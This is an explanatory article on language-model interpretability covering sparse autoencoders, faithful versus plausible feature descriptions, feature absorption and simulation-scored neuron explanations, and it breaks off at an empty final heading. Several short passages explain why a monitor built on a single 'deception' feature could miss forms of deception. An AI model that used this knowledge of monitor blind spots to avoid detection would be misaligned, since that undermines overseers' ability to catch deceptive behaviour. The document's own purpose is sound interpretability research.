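# Faithful analysis of language-model features compared with surface-level simulation

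## What a feature is and when an explanation of it is faithful

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Engineers specify how the network learns, but what it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability research studies those numbers to find out how a model arrives at its output. A common approach splits them into components called features and gives each a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Some of these descriptions are true of the computation the model performs, while others fit the text the model was reading but have little to do with what the model did with it. Readers can't tell which kind a description is from its wording.

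### Tokens, activations and neurons

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or sometimes single bytes. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates it using the tokens that came before. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. An activation with only two numbers could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real activations are far longer lists, but the same geometry applies, so researchers speak of directions in activation space.

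Each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes one position at a time. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of that network. Its value is a weighted sum put through a nonlinear function, and the neuron counts as active when the result is positive. Because the function acts on each coordinate separately, these coordinates are special directions, and it makes sense to ask what one of them responds to. The coordinates of a word embedding are not special in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a linear transformation to them, undo it in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with different axes.

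It seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to stand for only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many properties its own direction, but the properties interfere with one another, so when one is present, others register slightly too. If each property is rare, two seldom occur together and there is little interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny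 networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Two axes cannot line up with five directions, so a neuron lying along either axis would respond to several properties.

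Superposition is probably not the only cause of ambiguous neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The network predicts better with the ambiguous neuron, even though it has no superposition. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to design language models whose neurons each respond to one thing, and began decomposing the activations of trained models instead.

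### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The tool they used, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, likewise start from superposition as a possible reason why neurons resist short explanations. The method itself is older than language models: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of work on sparse coding. An SAE writes an activation h as

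h = b + Dz + e

Here b is a fixed offset, the same for every input. The columns of D are the feature directions, which together make up the dictionary. The list z holds one strength per feature, and on any given token most of the strengths are zero. Whatever remains is the error e. An encoder calculates the strengths: it multiplies h − b by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative results to zero. A decoder then computes b + Dz. Training adjusts both so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

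‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second penalizes active features, commonly by the sum of their strengths, and the constant λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this type on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

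A case with two numbers and three features fits on a few lines. Let the offset be zero and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Suppose the true activation is (1.4, 0.4) and the encoder returns the strengths (1, 0, 0.5). The decoder computes

1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4)

and the error is (1.4, 0.4) − (1.3, 0.4) = (0.1, 0).

The same dictionary can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of (1.4, 0.4, 0) or (1.1, 0, 0.5). With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.36 for the first, 0.32 for the second and 0.31 for the inexact (1, 0, 0.5), so the inexact reconstruction has the lowest loss of the three. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that, in general, a penalty on the sum of strengths pulls them down even when the SAE has picked the right features. Some newer designs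 avoid this by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strength.

In the example, the feature with direction (0, 1) has strength 0 even though the activation has a component of 0.4 in that direction, because the slanted feature already accounts for it. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activation. The model's later layers receive the full activation, (1.4, 0.4), not the features' reconstruction of it, (1.3, 0.4). An explanation based on features alone therefore omits part of their input, and experimenters who want to isolate the effect of editing one feature have to add the error e back.

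Neither term in the loss depends on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, conclude from this that SAE features, unlike neurons, are learned approximations and not parts of the model. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, gives a hypothetical example. A model has never seen Wikipedia in training, and someone trains an SAE on its activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, because it helps compress those activations, even though the model never learned a dedicated direction for it.

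Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that features might reflect only the data, and left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient summary after the fact. They were somewhat encouraged to find closely matching features in a second model trained from a different random start. But both models learned from the same data, which could still explain the match. Their tests of how features affect the model's output are more direct evidence on whether features reflect more than the data.

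### Where the words come in

An SAE gives a feature's position in a list and its strength, but no label such as "legal clauses". *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next step, which is to collect passages on which the feature is active and ask an ordinary language model for a label that covers them all. A person can also read the passages and write the label. Either way, the explainer works only from text, without information about the feature's direction or what later layers do when the feature is active.

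Feldhus and Kopf report that feature labels written by language models tend to be too broad and vary with the prompt and the choice of explainer. Tian and colleagues encountered the problem of broad labels while trying to get a language model to write new passages that would activate a given feature. In early trials, adding an automatic description of the feature to the prompt made success less likely.

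*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, here a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what the direction stands for. The word "feature" makes it easy to conflate the two, since speaking of "the sentiment feature" asserts both that the direction exists and that it stands for sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows the safer usage, applying the word only to the geometric object and treating its meaning as something that needs separate evidence.

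Part of that evidence comes from counting. Suppose 100 tokens in a sample of 10,000 belong to legal text, and a feature labelled "legal text" fires on 80 of them and on 99 of the others. Its sensitivity, the share of legal tokens it fires on, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of other tokens it does not fire on, is 99%. Yet only 45% of its firings are on legal text, because legal text is rare in the sample. Statisticians call this third figure precision, but Bricken and colleagues call it "specificity", so a paper that reports a feature's specificity could mean either 99% or 45% in this example.

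Low sensitivity can mean that the description is too broad, or that the feature fails to activate on text similar to the text that activates it. Tian and colleagues isolated the second cause by testing features without using their descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. The features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

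Poorly written passages could have produced the same result, so the researchers asked human judges to compare passages without telling them where each came from. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Poor writing therefore does not explain most of the misses, and about 6% of well-scored features are much narrower than their own examples suggest. The proportion among all features could differ, because the study excluded rare features and those that no longer fired on shortened passages, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 it sampled. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

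### Plausible and faithful

A description can score well on every count of this kind and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights words to explain a model's answers, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the system would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights contain no information about what the model based its answer on.

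Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human ratings can measure faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can be harmful. In one of their examples, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model made its prediction.

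They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than what it explains, so the two will always differ on some input, and a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. There is still no agreed measure of this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

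Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of whole predictions. An explanation of an SAE feature can be unfaithful because the description misrepresents the feature or because the feature misrepresents part of the model's computation. The forum post on SAE features gives a hypothetical example of the second failure. An SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays strategy games yields a feature that is active on just the deceptive moves, and "strategic deception" describes it accurately. But the model itself has no such feature. It computes something about power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor based on this direction would miss deception in other settings.

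### Three procedures that go by the name of simulation

Some confusion about features comes from the word "simulation", which people use to mean a test of a description, a rule that imitates a feature, or a language model's guess.

In the test, a scorer receives a description and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. Researchers then run the model under study and compare its real activations with the predicted ones. Feldhus and Kopf call this procedure predictive simulation. It resembles an older experiment, discussed by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which people try to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. A good match is evidence that the description summarizes when the feature fires, though Feldhus and Kopf caution that some of the match may come from the scorer's own ability to spot patterns.

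A surface rule uses only the text. Bricken and colleagues wrote one for a feature that responds to DNA sequences, modelling DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. They acknowledge that the rule has gaps. A token such as CAT occurs in both DNA and ordinary writing, so they scored groups of at least two tokens. The rule also misses sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which the feature responds to. Such a rule is very useful for comparison with measured activations. It becomes misleading when a tool runs only the rule and displays the result as the feature's activation, because the display would be the same for any model, or with no model at all.

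A language model can also list features on request. If asked which features a paragraph would activate, it may answer "formal register, 0.8" and "hedging, 0.6". Those figures look like SAE readings, but nobody extracted any activations to obtain them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a closely parallel case, in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The language model's answer may even be right that the paragraph is formal and full of hedges, but it describes the paragraph rather than any measured activations.

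### Four claims about a sentiment feature

Suppose an SAE feature is active on approving film reviews, and someone has labelled it "positive sentiment". Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, distinguish four claims a researcher might then make.

Recoverability is the claim that the structure an SAE finds was already there. Researchers can test it directly only when they know the true features, as they do with artificial data built from chosen directions. In one such experiment that the survey describes, with 128 known features, an SAE set to keep 20 features active per input recovered 98.4% of them, while one set to keep 50 active recovered 23.4%. With a real language model, researchers would have had no list of true features with which to make this comparison.

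Semantic interpretability means that a label such as "positive sentiment" lets us predict things about the feature that a rival label would not. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the explanation identifies computation the original model uses. Behavioural utility means success at a stated task, such as sorting reviews or making a model write more cheerfully.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence. Their scale leaves recoverability aside and divides usefulness into prediction and control.

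| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description is right | A label that rests on selected active examples | The description predicts activity on unseen examples, positive and negative | It also survives near misses and counterexamples, and does not fit similar features equally well |
| It predicts or diagnoses something | Correlation on the training data | Good results on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Results carry over to other data and are well calibrated; rival methods had the same supervision; checks for confounding and leaked answers |
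| It has a role in the mechanism | It is active together with other features, or behaviour changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Texts that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests for other pathways |
| It gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Rival methods had equally careful selection; tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

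The claim that a feature *predicts* sentiment requires only a correlation that holds up on new reviews. Joshi and colleagues place such evidence on the lowest rung of a ladder that runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on the same input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For example, an earlier layer might encode the presence of a star rating, which affects both the feature and the model's verdict. The feature would then predict the verdict without contributing to it. They also place automatic descriptions of features on the lowest rung, even when the descriptions predict activations on unseen text.

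To *steer* sentiment is to intervene, which supports a claim about the intervention's effect under the conditions tested. The effect can depend heavily on those conditions. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which researchers amplified a group of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B and had the model classify film reviews. The F1 score, a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, rose from 45.29 to 82.48 with one prompt template and from 86.43 to 89.39 with another. A claim that these features "control" sentiment is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the prompt.

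Showing that a feature *carries the model's own judgement* is harder, and a successful intervention may mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small numerical example, based on earlier work by other researchers, that can be read as a case of sentiment. An approving review produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and a neutral one produces (0, 0, 0). The model's verdict is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for the approving review and 0 for the neutral one. The first number differs between the reviews but does not affect the verdict. Changing the second number would change the verdict, but it is zero for both reviews, so the difference between their verdicts comes entirely from the third.

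Copying the approving review's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, into the neutral review changes the neutral activation to (1, 1, 0). The verdict changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the direction carried the model's judgement, but the third number stays the same. The intervention took its signal from a number the model ignores and wrote it into one that is normally inactive. Changing the first and second numbers separately would expose the problem, which is why the table lists tests for other pathways under stronger evidence.

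An experiment that removes the feature can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a feature the model uses look unused. If the model reaches its verdict by two redundant routes, removing a feature on one of them may leave the verdict unchanged.

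## Testing features against hand-written rules for Arabic script and first letters

A program can tell for certain whether a character belongs to the Arabic script, which depends only on its Unicode code point, or whether a word starts with S, which depends only on its first letter, but not whether a film review is approving. For features that seem to respond to properties that can be checked this way, a researcher can write a surface rule, run it over millions of tokens, and see where the rule and the feature disagree.

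### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues made the first careful comparison of this kind in 2023. Of the 4,096 features they had extracted from a one-layer model, they tested one that activates on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text, all written in Arabic script. They also tested features for Hebrew, DNA and base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. They say they chose features that were easy to analyze, so the results may not hold for typical ones.

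The Arabic rule gives each string of text s a score:

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]

P(s) is the probability of the string in the training data as a whole, and P(s | Arabic) is its probability in Arabic-script text. A positive score means that the string is more likely in Arabic script than in text generally. Instead of modelling Arabic writing, Bricken and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

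Putting this into the first formula cancels P(s) and leaves

score(s) = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

The rule sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string s has a character code reserved for Arabic, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is about 0.0013, the share of Arabic tokens in the training data, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string scores about −16.4, so the rule is nearly a yes-or-no test.

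Some tokens hold only part of a character. The tokenizer splits the letter ث, for example, into two one-byte tokens. The rule scores a lone byte by the fraction of its occurrences that belong to Arabic text. Each token gets the highest score of any string ending at that token, so English words earlier in the passage do not lower the score.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This second share, the feature's precision, was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. Some of the apparent false positives may be errors in the rule, which counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

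The weak activations matter, but less than their number suggests. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation strength, and most of this feature's total activation was on Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues caution that for larger models there is no conclusive argument that stronger activations have greater effects.

Sensitivity was harder to summarize. The feature missed some Arabic tokens, including five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the") in a random sample of text. A second feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. When a character is split into bytes, a third feature fires on the first byte and the main feature fires on the last. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between how strongly the feature fires and the rule's output over 40 million tokens, rather than a sensitivity figure. Missed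 tokens and false alarms both lower this correlation, so it does not show how common either was.

They calculated the same correlation for the other three features:

| Feature | Correlation with its rule | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The rule misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first byte of Hebrew characters |
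| Base64 | 0.38 | The rule also accepts other codes, such as hexadecimal numbers |

A low correlation can therefore result from a poor rule. In the DNA examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the feature was correct in all but two of the cases where it and the rule disagreed.

### From agreement to use

Comparing a feature with a rule can show that the feature correlates with a property of the text, but not that the model uses the feature. To test whether the model uses it, Bricken and colleagues looked at the feature's effect on the model's predictions.

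The researchers first multiplied the feature's direction by the weights between it and the output to estimate how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Most of the values were close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens, mainly Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them, had much higher values. Next, they ran the model on real passages with the feature's contribution subtracted. In the examples shown, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

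In a third test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held a feature at its highest observed value, and let the model continue. For the features they tried, the resulting text matched their interpretations.

They also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered an existing neuron. They searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic text for only one, which had one Arabic example, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with an absolute weight of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Anyone studying this model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it treats Arabic script separately.

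These tests are strong evidence that the model uses the feature when predicting Arabic text. They are weaker evidence that "Arabic script" is exactly the right description, because in ordinary text the script usually appears with particular languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls that keep the content the same, including transliteration. An Arabic sentence written in Latin letters wouldn't match the rule and shouldn't activate a feature for the script, but it might still activate a feature for the language.

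### One feature becomes several

The Arabic features that each respond to part of the Arabic text are an example of feature splitting. A larger dictionary trained on the same activations often has several narrower features in place of one from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

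Of the three base64 features, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is not a digit. The third feature had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Their base64 rule checks only which characters occur, so it could not have separated the three features.

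Splitting isn't necessarily a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants all the tokens starting with either can use both features. It is more troublesome when a feature seems to cover a whole category but has exceptions that nobody would guess.

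### Why "starts with S" goes silent on "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for such exceptions using first letters, where the right answer is always clear. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with two words, each followed by its first letter, then a third word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activation at the third word. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on this model.

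For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the full activation as input, and these were trained on examples labelled by spelling. The probe helps to interpret a feature's misses. If the feature for S is inactive on a word that starts with S, the activation may lack information about the first letter, or the feature may not detect it. Checking the feature against the spelling rule can't distinguish these cases, but if the probe classifies the word correctly, the information is there. On average, the best SAE feature for each letter did worse than the probe in every SAE they tested.

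Feature 6510 in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and a reader looking at its examples would have no reason to connect it with spelling.

The direction of feature 1085 nevertheless contains a little of the "starts with S" direction found by the probe. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.12 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0), about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But on "short", feature 1085 was about five times as strong as feature 6510 typically is on other S-words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

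Chanin and colleagues used ablation to test whether this affected the model's answer. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. For "short", removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after taking the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" through a feature that appeared to represent only that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the narrower feature has absorbed part of the broader one.

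### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Absorption can occur when one property always implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "sun" is s and the activation for "short" is s + t.

A dictionary that matches the two properties has the directions s and t. It gives "sun" the strengths (1, 0) and "short" the strengths (1, 1). An absorbing dictionary has the directions s and s + t, and gives "sun" the strengths (1, 0) and "short" the strengths (0, 1). Both rebuild the two activations exactly, so the error term in the loss is zero for both. The sparsity term is lower for the absorbing dictionary, because its strengths on "short" add up to 1 instead of 2. Many SAEs require every direction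 to have length 1, which would raise the absorbing dictionary's sum to √2, or about 1.41, still less than 2.

The encoder also has to keep the first feature from firing on "short", which it can do with the weights s − t. For "sun", these give (s − t) · s = 1, and for "short" they give (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0. The feature in effect detects words that start with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far absorption has gone. If both properties are present in a share p of the activations and the broader one alone in a share q, the average penalty is

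p(2 − δ) + q

while the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. Any increase in δ lowers the loss, as long as p is above zero. The proof covers only one family of dictionaries and assumes that each property always has the same strength.

They also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four known directions, one for each of four properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second property, present 5% of the time, occurred only together with the first, present 25% of the time. An SAE trained on this data learned a feature for the first property that switched off whenever the second was present. Both properties occurred together 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and the first occurred alone 20% of the time (q = 0.20), so the formula gives an average penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it.

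Less tidy data produced partial absorption. When the strength of the first property varied and both properties were present, the first property's feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and did not fire at all if that property was weaker than usual. Even when the second property occurred on its own 5% of the time, the first feature dropped to 0.67 whenever both properties were present.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs that replace the penalty on feature strengths with a fixed number of active features, either per input or on average over a batch. This happens because using one feature for two properties allows another feature to be active and improve the reconstruction.

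### How common it is

To count absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for their first letter. They counted a word only if one other feature had a clearly larger ablation effect than all the rest and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

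Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma 2 2B and others trained for the study on two more small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at a time, and they varied widely by letter. The true rates are probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed property or the main feature fires weakly. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

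The "al-" gap in the Arabic feature looks similar. Every "al-" in Arabic characters is also Arabic script, and this kind of relationship makes absorption more likely. Confirming it would require testing whether the second feature's direction contains part of the first's, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests the problem is more general. Absorption would help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, though it may not be the only cause. In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues give splitting and absorption as reasons not to assume that information is absent when a feature is inactive. This is a serious limitation when monitoring a model with a single feature for, say, deception. The feature could be right nearly every time it fires and still miss kinds of deception that activate narrower features instead.

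The survey also covers newer SAEs whose dictionaries are designed to relate broad and narrow features, for example by learning features at several nested scales or by linking each narrow feature to a broader parent. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the value of these designs depends on whether their features capture the distinction a researcher wants to study. First letters would be a good test because the correct answers are known in advance.

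### The Golden Gate Bridge, where no rule will do

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, one of which responds most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They could not reuse the method from the Arabic study because it requires a concept defined by a fixed set of characters or tokens.

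Anthropic reports that the feature fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. A tool that searched for the bridge's English name and displayed the matches as the feature's activations would find many of the right passages in English, but it would miss the pictures and the passages in other languages.

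Templeton and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge. They gave it a scoring guide and about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and had it rate how well each text fitted the description. They checked some of the ratings by hand. Opus rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the description. Weaker activations also occurred on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

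The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes the strongest examples and may give readers a false sense of security about the rest. The Arabic feature was also much less precise at low strengths, but the hand-written rule made it possible to measure the imprecision at every level. It is harder to judge how much the weak activations matter in Claude 3 Sonnet, since a feature in the middle of a large model affects the output through many later layers.

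Sensitivity is even harder to measure. Opus rated only texts on which the feature had fired, so its ratings don't show which references to the bridge the feature missed. Finding those would require a large collection of passages about the bridge, chosen without regard to whether the feature fired on them. For Arabic script, the rule provided a comparable collection automatically by labelling every token in the data.

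Tian and colleagues test a feature on new passages modelled on its own examples, so they don't need a rule. But this test could easily miss absorption. If none of the examples for a "starts with S" feature contains the word "short", the new passages may not contain it either, and the feature will seem more reliable than it is.

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by holding the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes and that the effect fits the feature's description, which neither a keyword search nor ratings by Opus could have shown. But the model never produces such a high activation by itself, and it may respond to one in ways that it never would to a normal activation. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the feature can make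 the model do, but weaker evidence of what it contributes when the model reads an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues tested the ordinary contribution of the Arabic feature more directly, by removing it from real passages in which it was active at its usual strength.

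## Neuron descriptions scored by simulated activations

The rules for Arabic script and first letters worked because a program could decide every case. Nobody can write such a program for most neurons and features, so researchers rely on descriptions in words. In 2023, a team at OpenAI scored such descriptions by having a language model predict each neuron's activations from its description. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward layers.

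### From examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and recorded each neuron's activations. They then gave GPT-4 a few of the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with each token's activation scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and asked it for a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe the idea as turning language models back on themselves.

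In a second call, a language model received the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Because the model gives each possible number a probability, the researchers could use the probability-weighted average as the simulated activation. If the model gave 0 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the simulated activation would be 2.

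The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s, over all the tokens in the test:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means the real activations rise in exact proportion to the simulated ones, and a score near 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulated ones account for.

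Suppose a neuron's real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 4 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and about 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 60, and the two sums under the square root come to 56 and about 83.3, so the score is

60 / √(56 × 83.3) ≈ 0.88

This is a very good score for a description that missed one of the neuron's two firings. Other predictions for the same six tokens would have scored as follows:

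| Predicted activations | Firings found | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | The stronger one | None | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | The weaker one | None | 0.29 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 | Both | None | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 10 | Both | One | 0.65 |

Predicting the second firing barely improves the score, because the correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations. A description can therefore leave out whatever the neuron responds to weakly and still score well. The score also doesn't depend on scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for the third token in the first row would still give 0.88. False alarms lower the score, but a description that is too broad won't produce any if the test has no passages that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

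### Few neurons scored well

Scores depended heavily on the choice of excerpts. In their standard test, Bills and colleagues mixed excerpts that strongly activated the neuron with excerpts drawn at random. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, the point at which a description accounts for about half the variation, and 189 scored above 0.9. With random excerpts alone, 732 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.7.

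Neither test is clearly better. Random excerpts represent ordinary text better, but a rarely active neuron may hardly fire on them, which leaves little to predict. Excerpts that strongly activate the neuron guarantee some firings, but they resemble the examples used to write the description. The drop from 5,203 neurons to 732 is a reason to treat even the 1.7% figure as generous.

In OpenAI's announcement of the work, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted under the paper's title, the team acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. They could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the description based on how the neuron responded to them. More capable explainer models also did better, though GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Training the models under study with a different activation function also raised scores.

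A neuron's description may score low because the explainer missed the pattern, the scorer applied a good description badly, or the neuron has no short description. To separate the explainer's failures from the neuron's complexity, Bills and colleagues made puzzles from invented neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew. They also compared GPT-4's descriptions with predictions based on individual tokens, a form of surface rule. This helped them find neurons with more interesting behaviour, such as some that respond to similes, because no list of tokens could predict when those would fire.

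To check the high scores too, the team replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's output changed. Descriptions with higher correlations generally did better on this test, but even those with very high correlations often failed to preserve the neuron's effect on the output. Errors that only slightly lower the correlation can significantly affect the later layers. Other researchers have since tried the same substitution with whole dictionaries of SAE features.

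### What "all and only" requires

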